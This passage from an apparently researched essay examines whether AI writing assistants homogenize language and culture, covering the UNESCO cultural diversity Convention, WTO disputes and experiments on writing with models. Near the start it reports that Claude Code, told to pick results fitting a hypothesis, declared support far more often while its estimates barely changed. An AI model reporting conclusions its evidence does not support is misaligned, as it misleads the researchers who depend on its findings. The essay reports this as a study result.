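Other comparisons in the same study are less favourable. The researchers measured the overlap between two analyses as the number of choices common to both, divided by the number that appeared in at least one. The median overlap was 0.70 among Codex's analyses, but about 0.45 among human analyses and among Claude Code's. The two agents' analyses overlapped more with each other (0.55) than either agent's did with the human ones (0.45 for Codex and 0.38 for Claude Code). Both agents also chose a narrower range of countries. A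 quarter of the human teams included Eastern Europe in at least one analysis, compared with two of Claude Code's 20 runs and one of Codex's. If most researchers gave this work to the same two agents, they might test more specifications and still neglect the same countries.

The agents' methods varied, but their conclusions could still be unsound. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, its estimates barely changed, but the share of runs that declared support for it rose from 10% to 90%. The agents also worked without a human partner, and a scientist who discards every unfamiliar analysis could narrow the range again before publication.

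### Avoiding the machine's style

Some people respond to the style of language models by writing differently. After researchers pointed out in early 2024 that ChatGPT overused "delve", the word became less common in the abstracts of scientific papers, according to work that Mezeklieva cites. "Significant", which ChatGPT also uses often but is less known for, kept becoming more common. People therefore resisted convergence outside an experiment, but only on a word they had learned to recognize.

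Mezeklieva tested whether such avoidance can continue once models learn from it. In 21 chains of five, 105 native speakers of English edited a short AI-written news article to make it read more convincingly as human work. Each person passed the result to the next, who also saw two examples from a model that had imitated the previous person's edits. A chain would have stopped if two people in a row judged that their edits had failed, but no chain stopped. Four of the five individual failures came in the last two rounds, which suggests that the task was getting harder.

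The texts still lost vocabulary. Mezeklieva used a score that reflects how long a text keeps introducing new words before repetition sets in, and it fell by about ten points a round. Chains with richer vocabularies tended to lose them faster, so the scores converged. Many participants had made the same changes, such as using plainer words and shorter sentences. Because there was no control group that edited for some other purpose, it is hard to know how much of the loss came from trying to sound human and how much from repeated trimming under time pressure. The participants also had no way to agree on new slang or conventions, as a community outside the laboratory might. Still, the result is a warning that people who try to sound unlike a machine can end up writing more like one another.

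Trott's *Language models and language change* raises avoidance only in a footnote, as a possibility that an earlier essay had missed. It mainly weighs homogenization against what Trott calls the nova hypothesis, that language will split into many small varieties, each tuned to a particular user or model. Trott warns against assuming that one model must be as uniform as one author, because a model has learned from far more kinds of writing than any person has. Trott would still bet on homogenization over the next few years, since most people use one of a handful of models and few try to get varied language from them.

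People also imitate chatbots' vocabulary, which counteracts avoidance. Yakura and colleagues found that the use of words typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve", rose abruptly in unscripted podcast conversation after its release. In their experiment with 496 people, a brief chat with a bot led participants to adopt its words, and the effect persisted after a distracting task. A writer who has given up "delve" may therefore still be picking up words less widely associated with ChatGPT.

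## The view that states should protect cultural diversity, now including AI

Defenders of cultural policy doubt that individual choices, such as a writer giving up "delve", are enough to keep a culture varied. They argue that a market for films, songs or books can lose variety even when every buyer acts sensibly, so governments should be free to protect local work. States have written versions of this argument into trade law since 1947. Members of a UNESCO treaty on cultural diversity now want to extend the argument to AI, although their proposals focus more on artists' rights and incomes than on the effects of millions of people writing with the same few assistants.

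### Identity, price and the size of the home market

The argument starts from the claim that cultural works have more than commercial value. In the *Convention on the Protection and Promotion of the Diversity of Cultural Expressions* (2005) of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, governments declared that cultural goods and services "convey identities, values and meanings" as well as having a price. Advertisers pay only for the viewing, but a television drama set in a country's own fishing towns, in the local dialect, may matter even to people who never watch it, because it helps preserve a language and stories that they share with those who do.

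The rest of the argument is about costs. Nearly all the cost of a drama goes into the first copy, so a producer with a large home audience can recover it there and sell the programme abroad for far less than a local one costs to make. The following example uses invented figures for one hour of drama to show the choice a broadcaster in a small country might face.

| | Imported | Local |
|---|---|---|
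| Advertising revenue | €150,000 | €200,000 |
| Cost to the broadcaster | €30,000 | €250,000 |
| Profit or loss | €120,000 | −€50,000 |

The local programme draws more viewers and earns more from advertisers, but the broadcaster buys the import. If its rivals make the same calculation, local producers lose their customers, writers and crews find other work, and after some years there may be little local drama left to choose. Viewers end up with fewer sources than they would have liked, even though no one has banned anything. Kleinberg and Raghavan's two employers were in a similar position.

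In this example, a quota or subsidy that gets the local hour made leaves the broadcaster or taxpayers to cover a gap of €170,000. That is worth doing only if the local hour gives the public at least €170,000 more than the import does in benefits that nobody pays the broadcaster for. People can accept all the figures in the table and still disagree about the policy, because benefits such as a shared dialect have no market price.

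### Cinema quotas, television and the 1993 dispute

The idea that cultural goods are not ordinary merchandise began with cinema. The Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de résolution européenne* traces the idea's history and cites the Blum–Byrnes agreements of May 1946, in which France gave American films more room in its cinemas as part of a settlement of its debts to the United States. In 1947, the countries negotiating the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) included a separate article on films.

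GATT generally forbids countries to treat imported goods worse than domestic ones once the imports have crossed the border. Article IV, which the WTO's *Special Provisions Relating to Cinematograph Films* reproduces with its drafting history, allows an exception for screen quotas. A country may reserve a minimum share of the screen time cinemas actually use for national films, measured over at least a year. Under a 30% quota, a cinema that shows films for 3,000 hours a year must give 900 hours to national films and can show films from anywhere in the other 2,100. The government may not reserve 500 of those remaining hours for Italian films, for example, unless it already had such a preference on 10 April 1947. Governments also agreed to keep the quotas open to negotiation. West Germany once promised to cap any quota it introduced at 27%, but withdrew the promise in 1956.

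It was unclear whether the article covered television. In the early 1960s the United States argued that restrictions on foreign programmes technically broke GATT's rule on equal treatment, though it accepted that some of the principles for cinema might apply to television. A working party could not agree, and the question came up again when Europe adopted its own television quota.

The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive of 3 October 1989 on the coordination of certain provisions* (1989) required member states to ensure that broadcasters reserved most of their airtime, excluding news, sport, games, advertising and teletext, for European works. Broadcasters also had to give at least 10% of their airtime or programme budget to European producers independent of them. Both duties applied only "where practicable and by appropriate means". A country that could not reach a majority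 had to stay at or above its average for 1988, or for 1990 in Greece and Portugal. Every two years, each government had to report its figures and explain any failures.

The same directive opened the market inside Europe by requiring member states to let in one another's broadcasts. Both this requirement and the quota served the Council's aim of creating "markets of sufficient size" for European producers to recover their investments, the advantage that the argument about costs attributes to large countries. A French channel could therefore fill its quota with German series. If every channel in Europe had bought the same German series, the quota would have protected the difference between Europe and America while reducing the differences among European countries. Member states could add stricter language rules to prevent this.

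The Council defined a work as European mainly by where its writers and crew lived and who produced or controlled it, regardless of its content. A series that copied an American one scene by scene would have qualified if it met these criteria. A script that a writer in Lyon developed from a plot by ChatGPT would also qualify under this definition.

In 1991 the United States asked for consultations about limits on non-European films on television. The European side replied that broadcasting was essentially a service, and GATT deals with goods. No worldwide trade rules covered services yet, but negotiators were writing some in the Uruguay Round of trade talks (1986 to 1994). In 1993 the United States pressed the European Community to open its audiovisual sector, and the Community, with France in the lead, refused. The two sides concluded the rest of the deal that December without settling the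 audiovisual question.

The resulting General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers film and broadcasting. However, a country has to open its market to foreign suppliers, or treat them like its own firms, only in the sectors it lists, and the Community listed nothing for audiovisual services. It also registered exemptions from the rule against favouring one foreign country over another, so it could keep arrangements such as co-production treaties with chosen partners. The cultural exception, at least in world trade law, therefore exists because the Community made no audiovisual commitments, not because a clause excludes culture from the agreement.

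Its supporters have to defend that gap whenever new talks begin. In 2013, as the EU prepared to negotiate with the United States, the French Sénat's *Proposition de résolution européenne* called for France to use its veto to ensure that the negotiating mandate explicitly excluded audiovisual services.

### The 2005 Convention

A treaty devoted to culture seemed likely to protect it more securely than a gap in a trade agreement. French senator Morin-Desailly (2026) recounts in *Proposition de résolution européenne visant à encourager l’élaboration d’un protocole additionnel* that France, Canada and Québec drove the negotiations and won the support of countries including China, Brazil and India. By her account, the United States did not object to cultural diversity in principle but resisted putting it into practice quickly. UNESCO's member states adopted the Convention on 20 October 2005. France's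 ratification bill, the *Projet de loi de ratification*, gives the vote as 148 to 2, with the United States and Israel against and Australia, Honduras, Liberia and Nicaragua abstaining.

Article 6, the centre of the treaty, lists measures that governments may take to protect or promote diverse cultural expressions on their own territory. These include regulation, public money, support for artists, public institutions such as broadcasters, and rules, including rules about language, that give domestic works an opportunity "among all those available" in the country. Governments may also help independent producers gain access to the means of production and distribution. The article sets no percentages and does not oblige governments to act. Under other articles, they may not use the treaty to restrict human rights such as freedom of expression, and they are supposed to promote openness to other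 cultures while protecting their own.

Article 20 covers the Convention's relationship to other treaties, and its two paragraphs are in tension. The first requires parties not to subordinate the Convention to other treaties, and to take it into account when they interpret those treaties or enter into new ones. The second provides that nothing in the Convention modifies parties' rights and obligations under any other treaty. Suppose a country has promised in a trade agreement to open its market for online video, and later wants a quota for local films. If the promise is ambiguous, the country can argue that the Convention supports a narrow reading of it, but the second paragraph makes it very hard to use the Convention to justify a quota that the promise clearly rules out. The Convention is therefore most useful before a government makes such a promise, because it gives ministers a recognized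 reason to refuse.

Most of the Convention's demands on governments are mild. Parties "shall endeavour" to create an environment in which people can make and access diverse works, to cooperate with one another and to integrate culture into development policy. Contributions to its fund for poorer countries are voluntary. Parties must, however, report every four years on what they have done. If two parties disagree about the treaty, they negotiate, and if that fails they can seek mediation by a third party or start a conciliation procedure. They must consider the conciliators' proposal in good faith but don't have to accept it, and a state can opt out of conciliation when it joins.

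These weak duties may have helped the treaty attract members, since a government gives up very little by joining. The treaty now has 160 countries and the EU as members. A treaty with fixed quotas and a court would probably have attracted fewer, and its drafters would have had to agree on which works deserved protection. The record of the treaty's firmest clause also suggests that stronger wording alone would not have achieved much. Article 16 requires developed countries to give preferential treatment to artists and cultural goods from developing ones. The International Federation of Coalitions for Cultural Diversity (IFCCD), which brings together some thirty organizations of creators, producers and publishers, calls this the most binding article in the treaty in its *Proposed Revision of the Operational Guidelines for the Implementation of the Convention*. In a June 2025 press release,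 the IFCCD wrote that the article "remains under-implemented to this day". The treaty's large membership shows that states liked its terms, but it is not evidence that their culture became more varied.

### A protocol for AI

The Convention does not mention AI, but its definition of cultural diversity applies "whatever the means and technologies used". A government could therefore already cite Article 6 to regulate assistants for the sake of diversity. Supporters of a new agreement want states to have duties as well as permission to regulate. The IFCCD's *Analytical Elements Related to a Survey on Legal Options* (2025) reviews existing international texts, including UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights. It finds none that is both legally binding and specifically about the diversity of cultural expressions. The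 IFCCD wants an additional protocol, which is a separate treaty attached to the Convention and binding only on the states that ratify it.

Eighteen experts selected by UNESCO's Secretariat had recommended such a protocol in December 2024. In June 2025 the Conference of Parties, the Convention's highest body, examined seven legal options. Four were non-binding, such as a declaration or a revision of the guidelines for applying the treaty. The other three were an amendment, a binding interpretation and a protocol. The parties decided to revise the guidelines and asked for further study of the rest.

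That study went to the Convention's Intergovernmental Committee, a smaller group of elected states, which met in Paris on 17–20 February 2026. The available accounts of its decision differ. The IFCCD (2026) reports that the Committee agreed to recommend that the Conference of Parties adopt a protocol to strengthen the Convention in the digital environment. Canada's coalition, the CDCE (2026), describes near-unanimous support, including from the governments of Canada and Québec. According to the European Coalitions for Cultural Diversity's *New ambition for cultural diversity and AI at UNESCO* (2026), the "almost unanimous support" was for developing a protocol. The International Publishers Association is more reserved, writing in its newsletter that the Committee is "moving forward with a preliminary study" of the options, which include drafting a protocol.

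The accounts are consistent if the Committee backed a protocol in principle and left its contents open. Its agenda item was a study of legal options, not a draft treaty. The coalitions had campaigned for this result, and the accounts of an earlier meeting give another reason to read their reports with some care. After the June 2025 meeting, the IFCCD announced that the parties had committed to continuing efforts towards a binding protocol, but the International Authors Forum's *IAF at the 10th Session of Conference of Parties* reported only that the Secretariat would go on analysing whether a protocol was feasible. Political support in February 2026 was broad, but governments often find it easier to support a treaty before anyone has written its obligations.

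As of December 2026, the protocol is still a proposal. The Conference of Parties has to approve it, and its next regular meeting is in 2027. Under the timetable the IFCCD gave in 2025, a protocol would be ready for adoption in 2029 at the earliest, with ratification after that. The revised guidelines should come sooner, though the Committee gave states more time to review the draft, and the IPA expects the new version to take effect only in 2027. The guidelines are not binding, and even a ratified protocol would bind only states, not companies. The United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, voted against the Convention and never joined it, so a protocol would affect these companies mainly through the laws of other countries where they do business.

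### What the coalitions and the French proposal ask for

The IFCCD wants the protocol to cover generative AI, linguistic diversity, the discoverability of cultural works and the transparency of platforms. Discoverability means making works easy to find, not just available. Speaking to the Committee for the IFCCD, Laforce asked for strong commitments to "the uniqueness of human creativity" and to the cultural rights of artists (*Preliminary study on feasible legal options for the implementation of the Convention*, 2026).

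In April 2026, seven international organizations of authors, musicians, screenwriters and other creators signed the IFCCD's *Joint Advocacy for Operational Guidelines under the 2005 Convention* (2026). They ask first that AI developers obtain permission before using protected works, pay the creators whose works contribute to a system, and disclose what they have used. They also want UNESCO to delete a clause from the guidelines that recognizes a right to use AI in the name of artistic freedom. They fear the clause would weaken the position of artists who prefer not to use AI, especially if an employer imposes it to save money. They also reject a clause supporting "ethical and responsible" AI for translation, dubbing and subtitling, because they regard these as creative professions that the clause would help to replace.

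Much of the evidence that supporters of this view cite is about livelihoods. According to the IFCCD, UNESCO's 2026 global report on cultural policy, *Re|Shaping Policies for Creativity*, records that 79% of creators see AI as a threat to their livelihoods. The IFCCD also cites a forecast by CISAC, the worldwide confederation of authors' societies, that AI will put 24% of music creators' income and 21% of audiovisual creators' income at risk by 2028 if the rules stay as they are. CISAC puts the total loss at €22 billion over five years. These figures are projections from an organisation that represents the people who would receive licence fees. Even if they turn out to be right, they measure lost income, not lost variety. A country could have fewer paid songwriters and more varied songs, or the reverse, though songwriters who earn less will presumably write less.

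Morin-Desailly's text in the French Senate has similar priorities. She tabled it on 24 July 2026 as a proposed resolution, and the Senate sent it to its committee on European affairs. It calls on the French government to get EU institutions to start negotiations on a protocol with five aims:

- more transparent recommendation systems and other algorithms that influence which works people reach
- better access to local and national works and to works from diverse cultures
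- fair pay for creators and other rights holders
- support for human and independent production
- cultural policies that apply fully online

She also wants governments to give first support to works from a human creative process and to prevent synthetic content from replacing human expression. In her introduction, she warns that digital technology may bring levelling and uniformity. But none of the five aims covers the suggestions an assistant makes to someone who is writing.

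### Creators' rights and users who write alike

Film quotas and discoverability rules deal with finished works that compete for an audience, but an AI assistant often helps make the local work itself. If a thousand Québec novelists took their plots from one model, every novel would still have a local author and a local publisher, and would meet a domestic quota. The proposals for AI mostly don't address this kind of similarity either.

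The IFCCD wants the guidelines to affirm that synthetic content cannot have the same protection as human expression, and to reserve public support for works from a human creative process. It also thinks UNESCO should not define how much human involvement is enough. But the participants in Doshi and Hauser's study wrote their similar stories themselves, with only an idea from GPT-4. A film fund would have to decide whether to treat such stories as human works, and if it did, it could end up funding many similar ones.

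Payment and permission have less predictable effects. Licence income could keep more professional writers at work, and their writing would add variety to what people read and what later models learn from. But developers might license large catalogues from big publishers and leave out small publishers because each contract takes time. Disclosure would at least let researchers see which languages and countries are poorly represented in the training data, but it would not by itself change how people write.

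Discoverability comes closer to the problem. UNESCO's draft applies it to conversational tools as well as to platforms with recommendation algorithms. If someone asks a chatbot for the best films of all time, a discoverability rule could bring local films into the answer, and an article based on that answer might then differ from one written in another country. The rule would have no obvious effect on requests for help with a plot, a complaint to the council or an essay on immigration, because none of these is a search for an existing work.

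The coalitions oppose or want to rewrite the clauses in UNESCO's draft that would most directly affect what models can write. One clause would support large language models in many languages, with good datasets for minority and Indigenous languages made in partnership with their speakers. Another would encourage developers to include works from developing countries in their training data. The signatories of the joint statement agree that homogenization deserves governments' "full attention", but they object to giving more data to a few very large and lightly regulated companies. The IFCCD adds that the clause on developing countries would weaken copyright and encourage "massive data appropriation". It would replace the clause on language models with support for unspecified initiatives in many languages, provided the communities concerned give their free, prior and informed consent.

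The signatories have a point that extra data can achieve only so much. Because preference tuning can favour common answers, a model could be trained on thousands of Quechua stories and still offer most users the same plot. But a model trained on hardly any Quechua will write it badly, and Quechua speakers who want help will have to use Spanish or English. For them, the lack of data also causes homogenization. The signatories prefer a diversity of models but do not explain how governments should bring it about. More suppliers might not be enough, because different companies' models already give such similar answers.

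The right to refuse AI that the IFCCD has suggested is meant to protect artists from employers, but it would also help collective diversity. It would preserve some writing that no model had shaped, and fresh human text slows the narrowing of later models. Its reach would be small if it covered only artists, because most people who use assistants are writing emails, homework or reports. The Convention was not written with these people in mind. It defines cultural expressions as the products of creativity that carry cultural content, and cultural diversity as the many ways in which "the cultures of groups and societies find expression". That wording fits the differences between Québec and France much better than the differences between two colleagues in Montréal who ask the same assistant to draft their reports.

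## The view that cultural protection costs more than it gains

Liberal critics of the 2005 Convention object to its focus on the cultures of groups and societies. They ask instead how much choice each person has, and they doubt that a government can keep a culture distinct without limiting its members' choices. Trade negotiators add that rules defended in the name of culture often just protect local companies from competition. Canada and China lost cases at the World Trade Organization (WTO) over such rules, and in 2026 the United States and Canada clashed over rules for streaming services.

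### More choice in each country, less difference between them

In *Creative Destruction*, the economist Cowen (2002) distinguishes diversity within societies from diversity across them. When one country sells a new kind of art to another, the buyers have more to choose from, but the two countries become more alike. Cowen calls such societies "commonly diverse" (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2012). He thinks critics of trade look only at the differences between countries, which are a poor measure of how much choice people in each country have. He points out that the world of 1450 was very diverse, but most people could enjoy hardly any of that diversity.

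Cowen also argues that trade gives artists materials, ideas and customers. Inuit artists carved little stone before 1948, when a white artist, James Houston, introduced them to soapstone. Selling the carvings abroad has since helped the Inuit keep many of their traditional ways of life. Large markets also support unusual tastes, because a recording that sells only 500 copies can make a profit if its buyers are easy to reach. DBx (2026), an economics blogger, quotes Cowen's observation that large cities usually offer more varied culture than small ones, and concludes that free trade has the same effect by enlarging the audience.

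The evidence for this view is better for music than for film. Cowen cites UNESCO data from around 2000 showing that domestic music had 96% of the market in India, 81% in Egypt and 71% in Ghana. He admits that Hollywood's success makes cinema a harder case, and that a world market favours action films over comedies that depend on wordplay. In *The Fate of Culture*, he also accepts that trade will destroy some irreplaceable small cultures. In Tahiti, for example, people have largely given up making fine bark cloth.

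Defenders of protection can accept Cowen's distinction and still worry that trade may reduce the world's total variety even as it gives each listener more choice. Suppose two countries that do not trade have ten different musical styles each. When trade opens, everyone can hear all 20. If four styles in each country then die out for lack of an audience, listeners have 12 to choose from instead of ten, but the world has lost eight styles. Listeners have more choice than before as long as fewer than ten styles disappear in total.

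Cowen expects new mixtures to make up for such losses. One of his examples is zouk, a style from the French Antilles. Its musicians borrowed from the Haitian bands then popular there, and zouk later caught on in Haiti. But governments in the region had limited the number of Haitian bands. The example shows that musicians can make something new from an import, but not whether zouk would have done as well without those limits.

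A market can also fail to produce a local film even when viewers value it at more than it costs to make. Suppose 40 people would pay €20 each to see the film and another 60 would pay €5. The film is worth €1,100 to them in total, but a cinema that charges everyone the same price can take at most €800, by selling only to the 40 keenest. If the film costs €1,000, no producer will make it without help. A blockbuster that all 100 people value at €8 would also bring in €800, though it is worth less to them in total. The example supports a subsidy of €200 more clearly than a quota, which would leave the producer or the cinema to bear the loss.

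Cowen's argument applies to AI assistants only if they give people more to choose from, as a bookshop full of foreign novels does. An assistant that offers most of its users the same plot does not meet that condition.

### Protecting people or peoples

In *The Case for Contamination*, the philosopher Appiah (2006) welcomes the mixing of cultures. He describes a royal festival of a centuries-old kind in Kumasi, Ghana. A friend who grew up across the street from him now lives in London, and the friend's brother lives in Japan. In a passage quoted in *Cosmopolitanism and contamination* (Rule, 2006), Appiah treats individuals, "not nations, tribes or 'peoples'", as the proper object of moral concern. He values cultural difference because people's choices matter, so he argues that it is wrong to preserve a culture by confining people to a way of life they want to leave.

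Appiah applies the same reasoning to art. In an essay excerpted in Madisonian's *Appiah on Cultural Property* (2006), he finds it odd to credit the Sistine Chapel frescoes to a people instead of to Michelangelo, and asks whether that would be the people of the Papal States, of Michelangelo's birthplace or of Italy. A government that claims to protect a nation's expression faces a similar question. The novels it supports are written by individuals, who may disagree about what the nation is like, and some may prefer foreign models.

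Preserving a culture can leave its people poor, as in Bhutan. When Cowen wrote, Bhutan charged visitors $200 a day and had kept Buddhist art and beliefs that were disappearing elsewhere, but poverty and malnutrition were widespread. Cowen hopes that places like Bhutan will keep their cultures alive, but he thinks no one should wish isolation and poverty on another people for the sake of a more diverse world.

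Goldbard, who writes about cultural policy, called Appiah's essay "muddled, short-sighted thinking" in *Cultural Complexity* (2006). A more specific reply is that most cultural policies don't confine anyone. A Québécois teenager can watch American series all evening whether or not the government funds French ones. Choosing to stay in a culture also takes resources that one person can't supply. A poet who writes in a small language, for example, needs a publisher and readers. Appiah's objection is therefore strong against bans on foreign works or limits on contact with outsiders, but weak against subsidies.

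### Official judgment and the American case against the Convention

If the law favours national expression, someone has to decide what counts as national. The Los Angeles Times' *WTO Rules on Canada Law on Magazines* describes a Canadian law from the 1960s that let advertisers deduct the cost of advertising in an American magazine only if the magazine was printed in Canada and the government judged 80% of its content to be Canadian. An official applying such a rule might have to decide whether a Toronto writer's profile of an American senator was Canadian. The European television quota mostly avoids this problem because it ignores content, but governments that want distinctive content tend to return to judging it.

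One of the main U.S. arguments against the Convention was that states could use it to control what their citizens read, watched and listened to. Louise Oliver, the American ambassador to UNESCO, made this argument in the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Ambassador to UNESCO Louise Oliver With Foreign Journalists* (2005). She also complained that the Convention's terms were vague, and said France had begun to call wine and foie gras cultural goods.

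The other main argument was about trade. On 3 June 2005, Robert Martin, who co-led the American delegation, told the negotiators that the draft was really a trade agreement and so exceeded UNESCO's mandate. He said in the U.S. Mission to UNESCO's *USG Delegation Final Statement at Cultural Diversity Negotiations* (2005) that UNESCO had bent its rules to admit the European Commission, which had authority over trade but not culture. He feared the treaty would weaken existing agreements and harm ongoing trade talks.

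The Americans also thought the process unfair. By Oliver's account, delegates received a completely new text in mid-April, and more than 120 countries had less than two weeks in May and June to negotiate its 34 articles. Supporters then refused to change a word. That October Oliver presented 28 amendments, including one to make the treaty "consistent with international obligations", and the other governments rejected them. Japan also wanted changes, but it called them clarifications and still favoured adopting the treaty that week, according to IP-Watch's *US, Japanese Calls for Cultural Treaty Change Meet With Resistance* (2005). Only Israel voted with the United States.

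Martin was right that trade was a large part of the Convention's purpose. France and Canada hoped it would help them resist demands to give up quotas and subsidies, according to *UNESCO Overwhelmingly Approves Cultural Diversity Treaty*. They replied that trade agreements had already made cultural policy a trade matter, so a treaty on culture had to address trade. The United States also had commercial reasons for its position. Citizens Trade Campaign's *U.N. Body Endorses Cultural Protection* (2011) reports that American films earned $16 billion at foreign box offices in 2004. Oliver was unhappy, though, that journalists kept asking her about Hollywood.

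Oliver's complaint about the rushed process was reasonable, but more time might not have produced agreement. Her amendment on international obligations would have put trade agreements first, which the Convention's supporters wanted to avoid.

### Canada's split-run magazines

The United States had already won a dispute with Canada over split-run magazines, which reuse the articles from their home edition but sell separate advertising in another country. The American publisher has paid for the articles at home, so it can offer Canadian advertisers low prices. Canadian magazines that pay for their own articles then lose advertising.

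Canada banned imports of split-run editions, but *Sports Illustrated* began producing one inside the country in 1993. In 1995 Canada introduced an 80% tax on the value of all advertisements in a split-run issue. The United States challenged the ban, the tax and the lower postal rates for Canadian magazines. A WTO panel found against the ban, the tax and the post office's ordinary commercial rates, but allowed a cheaper rate that the government funded. Canada appealed the finding on the tax, and the United States appealed the finding on the funded rate. The WTO Appellate Body decided both appeals in *Canada* (1997).

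Canada first argued that it was taxing advertising, a service, and had made no commitments on advertising under the agreement on services. The judges replied that the tax applied to editions of magazines, which are goods, so the rules on goods applied as well.

Canada had more success with its next argument. The panel had found that imported split-run magazines and Canadian magazines could be "like" products, but it had relied on an invented comparison between two editions of the same magazine. The Appellate Body threw out that finding. It then applied a broader rule, which a tax breaks if it meets three conditions:

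- **The products compete directly.** Canada said that readers wanted Canadian content and that American magazines could not replace it. But its own task force had called most imported magazines "a close substitute", and its heritage minister had said that the country must protect itself against split-runs.
- **The tax treats them differently.** Split-run editions owed 80% and ordinary Canadian magazines owed nothing.
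- **The difference protects domestic production.** The government had said openly that it wanted advertising money to go to Canadian magazines. The tax had also driven *Sports Illustrated* to move production of its Canadian edition back to the United States.

Canada also pointed out that imported and domestic magazines had kept steady shares of its market for more than 30 years, which it took as evidence that the two barely competed. The judges answered that the protection itself could have kept the shares steady.

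Canada also lost on the funded postal rate, for which the heritage department paid the post office to charge less. The trade rules allow a government to subsidize domestic producers without subsidizing foreign ones, but the judges held that it must do so by spending money, and they saw no reason to treat a reduced postal rate differently from a tax cut. Direct grants to publishers would therefore have been much safer.

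The case supports the critics' claim that cultural protection can be hard to tell from industrial protection. But Canada had a cultural reason for protecting the industry. Advertising pays for articles, articles attract readers, and readers attract more advertising, so a magazine that loses advertisers can decline. Foreign titles already made up 81.4% of newsstand sales. Canada was in an awkward position, because evidence that imports threatened its magazines was also evidence that the two competed. The judges did not have to decide whether the tax had made Canadian magazines more varied. The tax did some harm even to Canadian publishing, since *Harrowsmith Country Life*, a Canadian-owned magazine, gave up its American edition because of it.

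### China's state importers

The United States brought its case against China in 2007. China allowed only approved or state-run companies to import books, journals, films, music and videos, and it restricted distribution by foreign companies. *Chinese Import Restrictions on Publications and Entertainment Products* (McGivern, 2009) explains how the panel reached its decision in August 2009.

When China joined the WTO in 2001, it promised that within three years all enterprises in the country would be allowed to import and export goods. The panel read "all enterprises" to include foreign-owned companies registered there, so reserving imports for state companies broke the promise. The WTO's original members made no such promise, so this part of the ruling would not apply to similar rules in countries such as France or Canada. China argued that its film rules controlled content and services,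 but the judges held that films arriving on physical reels were also goods.

China then relied on an exception for measures "necessary to protect public morals". China said that cultural works shape a society's values and that it needed trusted importers to screen them. The panel assumed, without deciding, that China could use this exception, and that the banned content could harm public morals in China. But it was not convinced that letting only state companies import the works helped, and it accepted a less restrictive method suggested by the United States, in which government officials would check the content and private companies could import whatever the officials approved.

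China also lost on distribution. It had agreed to open some distribution services to foreign companies, but still barred them from wholesaling imported books and newspapers. The panel also found that China's commitment on distributing sound recordings covered the internet as well as discs. China appealed on several points, and the WTO Appellate Body's *China* (2009) upheld the panel's main findings that December.

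China had cited the 2005 Convention in its defence, the kind of use Oliver had warned about. The United States pointed out that the Convention says it does not change obligations under other treaties, and Australia agreed. Citing the Convention did not save China's restrictions, so Oliver's fear did not come true in this case, at least on trade.

The ruling did little to address her concern about freedom. China could no longer give state companies all the import business, but it kept its censorship and its limits on how many foreign films cinemas could show. Even the alternative that the United States had suggested relied on government censors. IP-Watch's *WTO Adopts Appellate Body Report on US China Film Distribution Dispute* (2010) reports that after the ruling, the Chinese delegation maintained that governments should regulate cultural goods differently from ordinary ones, while the EU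 said that China could pursue its cultural policies within WTO rules.

### Canadian streaming rules

By 2026 the United States was putting pressure on Canada through direct negotiations. The North American trade agreement, known in Canada as CUSMA, exempts Canada's cultural industries from most of its rules but allows the United States to retaliate with measures of equivalent commercial effect. On 1 July 2026 the United States declined to extend the agreement, so the three members will now review it every year (Van Dyk, 2026, *U.S. rejects CUSMA renewal, triggers annual review process, cites deal's 'shortcomings'*). Culture was only one of several grievances. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, told Global News that Washington feared China could use Canada as a back door into the American market (*U.S. flags concerns over Canada's ties to China*, 2026).

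Trade talks between the United States and Canada broke down on 21 August. The trade law professor Appleton (2026) writes in *They Already Had Almost Everything* that the two sides had the outline of a deal to lower tariffs on cars, steel, aluminium and lumber when, late that day, the Americans asked Canada to stop making Netflix show Canadian programmes. New American duties took effect just after midnight. Slashdot's *Canadian Streaming Content Becomes a US Trade Issue* (2026), summarizing a report by the broadcaster CBC, says that Canada refused a demand to end requirements that streaming services promote Canadian and French-language content.

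In *Why Ottawa Will Likely Join the U.S*, Geist (2026) recounts that Prime Minister Mark Carney said the American demands involved culture and the French language, while the United States denied that French was a concern. Geist suspects that the Americans also object to Bill 109, Québec's law on French-language content on streaming services. He considers the law unnecessary and unworkable, and unconstitutional because broadcasting is a federal matter. He expects the Canadian government to support a legal challenge to it. Canada could then be defending French content against American objections while opposing Québec's way of promoting it.

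*Big tech sent a wish list to U.S. trade negotiators* (Collins, 2026) reports that in November an industry group representing Amazon, Google, Meta and Apple complained to American trade negotiators about Canada's discoverability rules and its Online Streaming Act. These companies have a clear financial interest in ending the rules, just as Canadian producers do in keeping them.

Defenders can fairly say that making French programmes easier to find removes no American programme from the catalogue, so even by Cowen's standard it could widen viewers' choice in practice. But if Appleton's account is right, keeping the rules may have prevented Canada from getting lower tariffs on cars and steel. Workers in those industries would then be harmed by a cultural policy that mostly benefits other people.

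## Do people who write with an assistant produce more similar work?

In most controlled experiments, people who write with an AI assistant produce more similar work than people who write without one. The effect is small to moderate, and strongest when the assistant supplies the ideas. Without it, governments would have no reason to protect variety from AI assistants. Researchers usually randomly assign people to work with a model or alone, so the groups should differ only by chance in talent and taste, and then measure how similar the finished texts are within each group. This makes the experiments better evidence about cause than comparisons of human text with a model's own output. But most of them are short, and most give everyone the same task.

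### The first experiments

The evidence dates from 2023 and 2024 and comes from models that companies have since replaced. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) compared argumentative essays that people wrote alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. Essays written with InstructGPT were more similar to one another and less varied in vocabulary and content. GPT-3 had no clear effect, which fits the theory that preference tuning causes much of the loss of variety. Padmakumar and He also separated the model's words from the people's. The people's own words were no less varied, so the added similarity came mainly from InstructGPT's text.

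*Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson et al., 2024) compared brainstorming with ChatGPT to brainstorming with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards that gives artists cryptic advice. The 36 participants had more ideas with ChatGPT, and more detailed ones, but different people's ideas were more alike. The cards may have made ideas more varied than they would be if people worked alone, in which case the difference overstates how much ChatGPT reduced variety.

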